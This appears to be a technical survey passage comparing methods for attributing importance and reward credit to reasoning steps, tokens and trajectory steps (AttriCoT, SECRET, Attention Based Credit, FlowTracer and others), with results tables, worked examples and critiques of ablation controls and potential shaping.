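Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each step becomes part of the history for the next, much like the steps of a trajectory. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter et al., 2026) measures how much each step depends on the ones before it. Its method, AttriCoT, deletes one earlier step, leaves the rest of the text unchanged, and computes the probability the model then assigns to each later step.

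Suppose a step has an average log-probability of −0.2 per token. If that falls to −1.1 without step 2 and to −0.3 without step 3, those steps have importance scores of 0.9 and 0.1. AttriCoT fits a linear model to these measurements. When it removes only one step at a time and uses no penalty on large coefficients, the fit is exact and each coefficient is the measured drop.

The closest earlier method, from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), masks one sentence at a time and measures how much the model's probabilities change for all possible next tokens, not just the token it wrote.

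Wei and colleagues tested several rankings by removing the highest-ranked steps, up to 20 per cent of those available, and measuring how much less likely the later text became. The table gives the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for four reasoning models. Higher scores are better, and every row except AttriCoT shows the best version of the method for each model.

| Ranking | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
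|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Masking from *Thought Anchors* | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| A language model's own ranking | 136 | 154 | 62 | 72 |
| Attention set to zero in one block | 107 | 111 | 66 | 58 |

AttriCoT performs best partly because the test, like the method, deletes steps and measures the log-probability of the same text. If only one step is removed, no ranking can beat AttriCoT's default version, because it has already identified the step whose removal lowers that log-probability the most.

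For the variant in the last row, Wei and colleagues set the attention to a step to zero in a single transformer block and passed the result through a short approximation of the rest of the network, rather than ranking steps by raw attention weights. This method therefore accounts for value vectors but misses any information that other blocks take from the step. It reached only 35 to 51 per cent of AttriCoT's score, even though they picked the best block after trying several. The main comparison has no random ranking, so we can't tell how much better than chance this is. The result does suggest that intervening on one block's attention is a poor substitute for removing a step from the whole network.

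Deleting a step but keeping the later ones can also hide its importance. Suppose step 3 of a calculation finds that a room has an area of 20 square metres, and step 6 repeats the figure. After step 3 is deleted, the answer is still likely because step 6 contains the figure. Bogdan and colleagues also used resampling, in which the model writes a new continuation after a change. If the new continuation never reaches the figure, step 3 matters a great deal. Resampling takes far more computation because the model has to generate new text instead of only scoring existing text.

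The same choice arises with trajectories. If we delete the step where the agent picks up the key from a recorded history but keep the later images of the agent carrying it, a world model will still predict that the door opens. If we instead rerun the episode from that step and have the agent walk past the key, the rest of the episode changes. A reward prior is supposed to reflect the consequences of a step, so the second test is closer to its purpose.

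### Changing an agent's actions

Work on explaining trained agents uses this second kind of test. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) fits a model to predict an episode's final reward and extracts an importance score for each time step from that model. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a second network to replace as many of the agent's actions as possible with random ones without changing the agent's performance, and the steps it leaves unchanged are treated as important. To check such scores, researchers replace the agent's actions at the steps identified as important and measure how much the reward drops.

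In the corridor task, a random action during the wait reduces the return only slightly, while one at the key step may leave the agent without the key and therefore without the reward. A random action while the lamp is blinking doesn't affect the return. Measuring the loss of reward therefore separates reward importance from predictive importance, which removing steps from a world model's input can't do.

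The test measures how much an action matters at a given moment under a given policy. If the agent can pick up the key one step later, replacing the pickup action with a random one barely lowers the return, and the whole event looks unimportant. Replacing the actions over several neighbouring steps would reduce this problem but make it harder to tell which of them mattered. The test can also miss a state that determines the return whatever the agent does, such as a starting position from which it can't fail.

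The procedure would be simple to apply to Hindsight PRIOR. For each clip, researchers would randomize the agent's actions at the five steps with the most attention, continue the episode, and compare the loss of reward with the loss from randomizing actions at five other steps. The benchmarks run in simulators, which can return to a stored state, so the experiment needs no new theory or human feedback.

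### Faults in removal tests

Removal is an imperfect standard because a large effect can come from the unnatural input it creates. Suppose a lamp blinks every five steps, and the world model predicts the next blink by counting the steps since the last one. Deleting any corridor step in between makes the count one too low, so the model predicts the blink a step late. Each of these steps therefore looks important, even though replacing it with another view of the same corridor would leave the prediction unchanged.

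Rescaling the remaining weights after a removal also distorts the measurement. If a step with a weight of 0.6 is removed, every other weight rises by a factor of 2.5, so the measured effect combines the loss of that step with the exaggeration of the rest. Without rescaling, the output shrinks, which may make it just as unlike the inputs the later layers were trained on.

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, studied an unusual language model in which softmax weights set how much each layer takes from earlier layers. The study removed sources, rescaled the remaining weights, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer on a simple retrieval task. These weights apply to earlier layers rather than past steps, but the comparison between weight and effect is the same.

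| Source | Weight before attention | Effect | Weight before feed-forward layers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Latest completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

The source with the largest weight does not have the largest effect in either half of the table. Before the feed-forward layers, the embedding gets 0.228 of the weight and the current block gets 0.603, but the embedding has five times the effect.

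For comparison, Javadov gave an ordinary model a fixed schedule of weights that ignored the input's content and put an average of 0.84 on the current block. The weights agreed with the effects of removal. Removing the current block lowered the log-probability by 8.24, while removing any other source changed it by 0.02 or less. Agreement with removal therefore doesn't prove that the weights respond to content. A world model that always attends to the latest step could pass a removal test without identifying any particular state as important.

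Another difficulty is that a model can have backup pathways, where other parts of the network compensate for a missing one. Removing parts one at a time then has a smaller total effect than removing them all together. In Javadov's trained model, removing the current block, the older blocks and the latest completed block one at a time lowered the log-probability by 4.18, 1.80 and 0.08, or 6.05 in total. Removing all three at once lowered it by 24.98. Backup pathways could explain the gap, but it could also arise because a network left with only its input embedding behaves abnormally.

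Coding mistakes can be just as serious. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined a program that was supposed to switch off single heads in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads. The program set part of the attention block's output to zero after the block had mixed its heads, so it removed a bit of every head. Its scores had a correlation of 0.06 with those from the corrected version, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. Anyone who removes a past step from a world model can make a similar error, for example by deleting the state but leaving the action, or by blocking the step in one layer when later layers can still get its content from a neighbouring step.

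Huang also shows why removal needs matched controls. Removing the five heads with the largest effects on a copying task lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average on examples not used to select them. Removing random sets of five heads lowered it by 0.03, and removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.05. For past steps, the matched control would be other steps at a similar distance from the prediction. Recent steps usually matter more than old ones, so if removing a high-attention step has a larger effect than removing a random step, that may only show that attention favours recent steps.

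Controlling for layers did not establish what the heads did. Huang compared the effect of removing them on copying with the effect on arithmetic, which the model couldn't do at all. The difference was 0.14, and 8 per cent of random sets produced a difference at least as large. In a larger repeat, the difference fell to 0.06, and 27 per cent of random sets matched or exceeded it. Part of the effect may be general damage to the network. Huang used log-probabilities because accuracy in arithmetic was already zero and couldn't reveal such damage.

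Removing an attention sink at the start of a clip could cause this kind of general damage and spoil every prediction the world model makes. Removing the key step should spoil the prediction at the door but barely change the predictions in the corridor, so measuring the effect in both places would help to tell the two cases apart.

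## Attention as a way to share out reward in other methods

Hindsight PRIOR takes its weights from a model that predicts states, so at best they identify the steps that help to predict states. Other methods take attention weights from models that predict rewards, people's preferences or the next word of a text. The difference matters because training moves attention towards whatever helps with the model's task. In the corridor example, attending to the blinking lamp helps a model to predict the next image. It doesn't help to predict the reward, so a model that predicts only the reward should attend to the key.

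### Attention from a model that predicts the reward

SECRET, which Ferret, Marinier and colleagues introduced in *Self-Attentional Credit Assignment for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), uses a transformer with one attention layer and one head. The model reads a trajectory and predicts at each step whether the reward is negative, zero or positive. When it gets a nonzero reward right, its attention weights divide that reward among the steps so far. The credit of step $t$ is

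$$c_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \alpha_{t \leftarrow i}\, r_i$$

where $\alpha_{t \leftarrow i}$ is the weight on step $t$ when the model predicts the reward $r_i$ at step $i$. If the model predicts the reward of 1 at the door with a weight of 0.7 on the key step, picking up the key gets a credit of 0.7.

To make the model attend to past states, Ferret and colleagues hid part of each state, for example by cropping the picture of a grid to the 3 × 3 cells around the agent. Hindsight PRIOR's world model, by contrast, receives the complete state.

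Ferret and colleagues tested the weights in a grid world they built called Triggers, which contains switches and prizes. A prize is worth +1 if the agent has already activated every switch and −1 otherwise. They counted a step as important if its weight exceeded 0.2. On grids not used in training, 96 per cent of the important steps were switch activations, and these steps included 94 per cent of all activations.

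This is strong evidence that attention can find the steps that earn a reward, though under favourable conditions: one layer, one head, and a reward that the model can't predict without the switches. The test also checks only which steps have large weights. With three equally necessary switches, weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 would pass, as would equal ones. A reward predictor can also rely on evidence of the reward that didn't cause it. If a light turned green once all the switches were on, the model could attend to the light and credit it for the reward.

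### Why shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

SECRET doesn't pay out the credit directly. It uses the credit of the step leading into each state to compute a potential $\Phi$ for that state, and changes the reward by potential shaping. Comparisons of whole trajectories can't detect such a change, and here the same property is useful. Along a trajectory from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the discounted additions come to

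$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is 0 when the episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and no action can change that. Likewise, all ways of continuing from any later state $s$ lose the same $\Phi(s)$, so the best one is still the best. Ng, Harada and Russell published this theorem in 1999.

Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the state right after the pickup has a potential of 0.7, while all other states have 0. The agent gets 0.7 for picking up the key and loses 0.7 on its next move, so a success is still worth 1 in total. Early in training, the 0.7 gives the agent a reason to take the key before it has learned that the key opens the door. If the attention weights had wrongly credited a spot in the corridor, the agent would get 0.7 for stepping there and lose it on leaving. It might waste time there at first, but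 going back would add nothing to its total reward. With a plain bonus of 0.7 per visit, it could get more reward by walking back and forth than by opening the door.

Wrong weights in SECRET can therefore slow down learning, but they can't change which policy is best. The theorem doesn't cover how good the learned policy will be after limited training.

The potential also depends on how often a state is visited. Ferret and colleagues sum a state's credit over all recorded visits and divide by the number of trajectories, not by the number of visits. A state with a credit of 0.7 that occurs once in every ten trajectories gets a potential of 0.07, while a state with a credit of 0.2 that occurs once in every trajectory gets 0.2.

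Agents with SECRET learned visibly faster than agents with only the environment's reward, in Triggers and in a 3D puzzle where keys open doors. SECRET also helped on larger grids and when Ferret and colleagues reversed the controls. They did not test a potential built from equal or shuffled weights. Equal weights would also give a positive potential to states on the way to a prize, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on attention.

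### Sharing out a language model's score

A language model that learns from preferences writes a text one token at a time, and a separate reward model scores the finished text. The tokens are the steps, and the score is a single reward at the end. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide this score among the tokens according to the reward model's own attention. Their method, Attention Based Credit, takes the last layer's weights at the final token, averages them over heads, and rescales them to sum to 1 over the tokens that the language model wrote. This leaves out the prompt, and with it any attention sink at the prompt's first token. For a text of $T$ tokens with score $r$, token $t$ gets

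$$r_t = \beta\, \alpha_t\, r + (1-\beta)\, r\, [t = T]$$

where the bracket is 1 for the last token and 0 for all others, and $\beta$ sets how much of the score the method shares out.

The table gives the average reward over the course of training, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Task | Whole score at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
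| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

Attention clearly did best on film reviews. On summaries, its lead over equal shares was within the uncertainty. In dialogue, equal shares alone gave 0.66 of the 0.77 gain, so most of the benefit comes from rewarding every token, regardless of the attention weights. When Chan and colleagues made the film reviews longer, training with a single final reward often failed, while all the methods that rewarded every token, including equal shares, stayed stable.

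Sharing out reward using the attention weights of the language model that was writing the reviews worked slightly better than equal shares, but only about as well as a single final reward. The writing model and the reward model both started from the same version of GPT-2, so their attention weights differ mainly because of what each model learned to do afterwards. This supports the idea that the training task determines how useful the weights are for reward, although the evidence comes from one task.

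Chan and colleagues present their method as potential shaping, where the potential is the score multiplied by the total attention on the tokens written so far. The theorem behind potential shaping requires one potential per state, but the score and the weights both depend on the finished text, so a half-written text has different potentials depending on how it continues. The shares add up to the score, so each finished text keeps its total reward. That would leave the best policy unchanged if training compared only totals, but they train with PPO, which adjusts each token's probability according to the rewards from that token onwards.

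For example, suppose a half-written text can continue in two ways and $\beta = 1$. One continuation leads to a score of 10, with 80 per cent of the attention on the tokens already written, so the new tokens get a reward of 2. The other leads to a score of 8, with 50 per cent of the attention on the old tokens, so the new tokens get 4. The training signal therefore favours the lower-scoring text. Wrong weights can change the result of training as well as its speed.

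### Where wrong weights can change the best policy

Preference Transformer, which Kim and colleagues published in 2023, learns its weights and rewards together from people's preferences. It replaces the sum of rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum,

$$\sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t$$

in which each reward can depend on the history as well as on the current step, as Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) summarize it in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Predicting preferences is closer to the purpose of a reward function than predicting states. The difficulty is that the preferences only constrain the products of weights and rewards. In a two-step clip, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 with rewards of 2 and 4 give products of 1 and 2. So do weights of 0.25 and 0.75 with rewards of 4 and 2.67. The clip's score is 3 in both cases, but a different step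 has the higher reward.

In their tests of search-based weights, Gao and colleagues found that Preference Transformer's rewards varied more within a clip than those of a standard reward model without attention, but still differed substantially from the true rewards. On eight MetaWorld tasks with 100 comparisons, Preference Transformer averaged a 34 per cent success rate, against 45 per cent for the standard model. With 200 comparisons, the averages were 39 and 42 per cent respectively. These results come from the developers of a competing method and involve very few comparisons, but they show that attention learned from preferences doesn't reliably improve on an unweighted sum of rewards.

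Temporal value transport, a 2019 method by Hung and colleagues, uses an agent's memory reads instead. As Ferret and colleagues describe it, the agent has an external memory and learns to reconstruct its own observations and rewards. When the agent reads an earlier step from memory, the method passes value from the present back to that step. In simplified form, if the agent reads step $t$ at a later step $t'$, the learning target for step $t$ becomes

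$$r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) + k\,V(s_{t'})$$

where $V$ is the estimated future return and $k$ is the fraction passed back. If the agent recalls the key while it stands at the door, the key step receives some of the door's value immediately, without waiting for it to spread back through the corridor. But memory reads also help to reconstruct images, so the blinking lamp could receive value too. Nothing later subtracts that value, as shaping would, so a wrong read could make a useless state permanently attractive.

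Hindsight PRIOR also lacks the protection of shaping. Shaping starts from a known reward and adds terms that cancel out. A prior is applied while the reward function is still unknown, so it influences which function the method learns. If the attention weights move the door's reward to the key, Hindsight PRIOR lacks the penalty for leaving the key unused that would offset the change under shaping.

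### Scaling credit for reasoning tokens

When a program can check a language model's answers, as in mathematics, training often needs no reward model. GRPO, a common algorithm for such tasks, has the model write several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer gets the same result, called the advantage. If two of four answers are right, every token in the right answers gets an advantage of +1 and every token in the wrong ones gets −1.

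Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, multiply the advantage of selected tokens by 1.5. They select them by the attention weights of the language model itself, using two measures. One measures how far back a token looks, with distances capped at ten tokens, and a sharp change in this value marks the start of a new phrase. They call the tokens at these points preplan tokens. The other measures how much attention a token receives later:

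$$\text{FAI}_s = \frac{1}{|\mathcal T(s)|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal T(s)} \bar A_{t,s}$$

Here $\mathcal T(s)$ contains the tokens 10 to 100 positions after $s$, and $\bar A_{t,s}$ is the average weight that token $t$ puts on token $s$ in heads that attend far back. Tokens with high values are anchors. The measure is an average, so early tokens don't score higher just because more tokens follow them. The full method boosts the 40 per cent of tokens that score highest. If an anchor depends mostly on its immediate neighbours, the method shifts part of the anchor's boost to the preplan token before it.

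FlowTracer, from Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, follows attention along paths from the question to the answer. Let $W_{ik}$ be the weight that token $k$ puts on an earlier token $i$, averaged over heads and the middle layers. The method computes how much of each token's influence reaches the answer, and from that the share of the flow leaving $i$ that goes to $k$:

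$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k), \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

$h$ is 1 at the answer. Suppose an intermediate result and a filler phrase each put a weight of 0.4 on the question, and the answer puts 0.5 on the intermediate result, 0.1 on the filler and the rest on itself. Then $h$ is 0.5 for the result, 0.1 for the filler and 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24 for the question. The result gets 0.2/0.24 = 83 per cent of the flow, although it and the filler put the same weight on the question. FlowTracer multiplies the advantage by 1.5 for the 40 per cent of tokens with the most flow. Like attention rollout, it tracks information through intermediate positions but leaves out value vectors.

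Both papers compare their method with three controls: equal credit, randomly chosen tokens and high-entropy tokens, where the model was most uncertain what to write. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters and responses of up to about 1,000 or 8,000 tokens. The maths scores are averages over five benchmarks. The control scores are from Li and colleagues and differ from those in the FlowTracer paper by at most 0.4 points.

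| Task | Equal credit | Random tokens | High-entropy tokens | Preplan-and-anchor | FlowTracer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 4B, 1,000 tokens | 37.1 | 37.1 | 37.2 | 39.2 | 39.4 |
| Maths, 4B, 8,000 tokens | 44.8 | 44.7 | 44.5 | 47.3 | 48.6 |
| Maths, 8B, 1,000 tokens | 39.4 | 39.6 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 43.4 |
| Countdown number puzzle, 4B | 52.6 | 55.0 | 57.7 | 63.1 | 63.2 |
| Mixed questions, 4B | 48.0 | 47.8 | 48.0 | 50.1 | 50.2 |

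Attention-based selection beat the best of these controls by about 2 to 5.5 points. FlowTracer hardly improves on the full preplan-and-anchor method in four of the five rows. Dong and colleagues report larger leads over attention because their attention baseline's scores match those of Li and colleagues' simpler variants, not the full method.

The reversed test, in which Li and colleagues boosted the 40 per cent of tokens with the lowest combined scores, is more informative. The 8B model's maths average fell to 32.5, well below the result for random tokens. Boosting every token gave 39.8. The gain therefore depends on which tokens receive the boost, and larger updates alone don't explain it.

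The gain from attention also depends heavily on how many tokens are boosted. Boosting 40 per cent of tokens gave a score of 43.2, while boosting 20, 60 or 80 per cent gave 40.6, 40.2 and 40.7. FlowTracer's gain also shrinks away from 40 per cent, with scores of 40.1 at 20 per cent and 40.2 at 60. If the researchers chose 40 per cent because it did best on these benchmarks, the main results overstate what attention would add on new ones. The tables also have no error bars.

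Both groups also tested whether the selected tokens influence what follows. Li and colleagues forced the model to write a different token at a chosen position and let it continue. The average word overlap between the new continuation and the original was 0.53 after a change at a high-scoring position and 0.63 after a change at a low-scoring one. Dong and colleagues blocked attention to 20 per cent of the tokens while the model rewrote its solution. The final answer changed in 46 per cent of cases for high-flow tokens, 30 per cent for random tokens and 15 per cent for low-flow tokens.

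Many of the high-flow tokens are punctuation marks, line breaks and mathematical symbols. When Dong and colleagues boosted only high-flow delimiters, the 4B model scored 38.8, compared with 37.6 for high-flow content words, 39.4 for the full method and 37.1 for equal credit. Delimiters may matter because they collect information from the preceding clause. But any training method that emphasized punctuation might work about as well. The experiment can't rule this out because it still used flow to choose among the delimiters.

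Using the sizes of the flow values worked much worse than using only their order. Scaling each token's advantage by its raw flow lowered the 4B score to 28.7, and the best smoothed version reached only 37.4. Dong and colleagues conclude that flow is better for ranking tokens than for setting exact weights, which is a concern for Hindsight PRIOR and Attention Based Credit because they use the exact weights. However, multiplying the advantage of the top 40 per cent of tokens by 3 instead of 1.5 lowered the score almost as much, to 29.7. The raw values may therefore have failed because a few tokens got enormous updates, not because the proportions were wrong.

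These methods also lack shaping's protection against changing which choice training favours. Suppose the model can choose between two next tokens, one leading to a right answer 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. If right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1, the tokens' average advantages are 0.2 and 0. Now suppose the second token receives enough later attention to multiply its advantage by 1.5, but only when the answer is right. Its average rises to 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.25, so training favours the worse token.

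### Weights that don't come from attention

For each step in a clip, the search-based method of Gao and colleagues measures the distance $d_t$ to the most similar step in the expert demonstration and computes

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(-d_u/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. On the eight MetaWorld tasks, using these weights in the Bradley-Terry formula raised average success from 45 to 62 per cent with 100 comparisons, and from 42 to 69 per cent with 200. The method had access to one expert demonstration that the standard reward model did not use, so some of the gain may come from this extra information.

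A step can be similar to the expert's without being important. If a clip follows the demonstration exactly, all distances are zero and all weights are equal, so a corridor step counts as much as the key step.

Hindsight preference learning, the method of Gao, Fang and colleagues, deals with lucky outcomes. In their example, a gamble leads to a good state 10 per cent of the time and otherwise to a bad one, while a safe option leads to a neutral state. The preference data contain three comparisons of the gamble with the safe option, and the gamble wins two because it happened to succeed. A standard reward model therefore gives the gamble the higher reward.

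Their method learns a reward that depends on what happens afterwards, and then averages over possible futures:

$$r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\big[r(s,a \mid \sigma)\big]$$

The futures $\sigma$ come from a model trained on a larger set of trajectories without preference labels. If the gamble is worth 1 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails, its average reward is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, below the safe option's 0. Dividing a clip's return by attention can't correct this kind of error, because the weights don't show how unusual the outcome was. The method uses a transformer to summarize the future but doesn't treat the attention weights as scores.

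*Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) masks parts of a solution, measures how much less likely the answer becomes, and weights the reasoning tokens by that drop. This weighting raised accuracy on GSM8K school mathematics problems by 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points in models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. Reversing the weights hurt performance, which the paper presents as confirmation that the weights capture real causal structure. However, the reversal may also have moved credit to a different part of the solution, for example from the calculations near the end to the opening sentences. A control with random weights at similar positions would separate these explanations.

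### What a gain in training shows about the weights

How much a gain shows about the weights depends on the control.

| Control | What a gain over it supports | Methods compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| No reward on earlier steps | Earlier steps should get some reward | SECRET, Attention Based Credit |
| Equal shares or equal credit | Uneven weights help | Hindsight PRIOR, Attention Based Credit, preplan-and-anchor, FlowTracer |
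| Random choice of steps | It matters which steps get more | Preplan-and-anchor, FlowTracer |
| Reversed order | The order is better than its opposite | Preplan-and-anchor, FlowTracer, span masking |

None of these controls tests whether a step with twice the weight should get twice the reward. A gain over random steps can also come from a feature that only correlates with importance, such as punctuation or position.

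A high return by itself is even weaker evidence. Gao and colleagues avoided D4RL, a collection of offline reinforcement learning tasks, because earlier work had shown that agents can get high returns there even with incorrect rewards. Under potential shaping, perfect and useless weights also lead to the same best policy, so if both agents train long enough to reach it, we can't tell from their final scores which weights were better.

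The accuracy of the weights needs to be measured separately, as in the comparison with known switches in Triggers. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) similarly uses a counterfactual test to identify the tokens that affect the outcome, then measures what share of them each credit method includes among its top-ranked tokens. It also uses random weights and entropy as controls in training.

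Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, defines the causal credit of an action $a$ as a difference between two continuations from the same situation $z$:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a) - R(a') \mid z\big]$$

where $a'$ is a reference action and everything afterwards follows the same rules. If researchers can restore the situation exactly and run both actions, the average difference is an unbiased estimate. Zhang treats scores from a predictive model as stand-ins until someone checks them against such a test.

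Zhang also proves that recorded histories may not show even whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose a hidden signal tells an agent which of two levers to pull, the agent always obeys, and it always gets the reward. The left lever might always work and the right one only when the signal points to it, or the reverse. The records are identical in both cases, so a model trained on them would have the same attention weights whichever lever was better. In a simulator, researchers could find out which lever was better by restoring the moment before the choice and pulling the other one.
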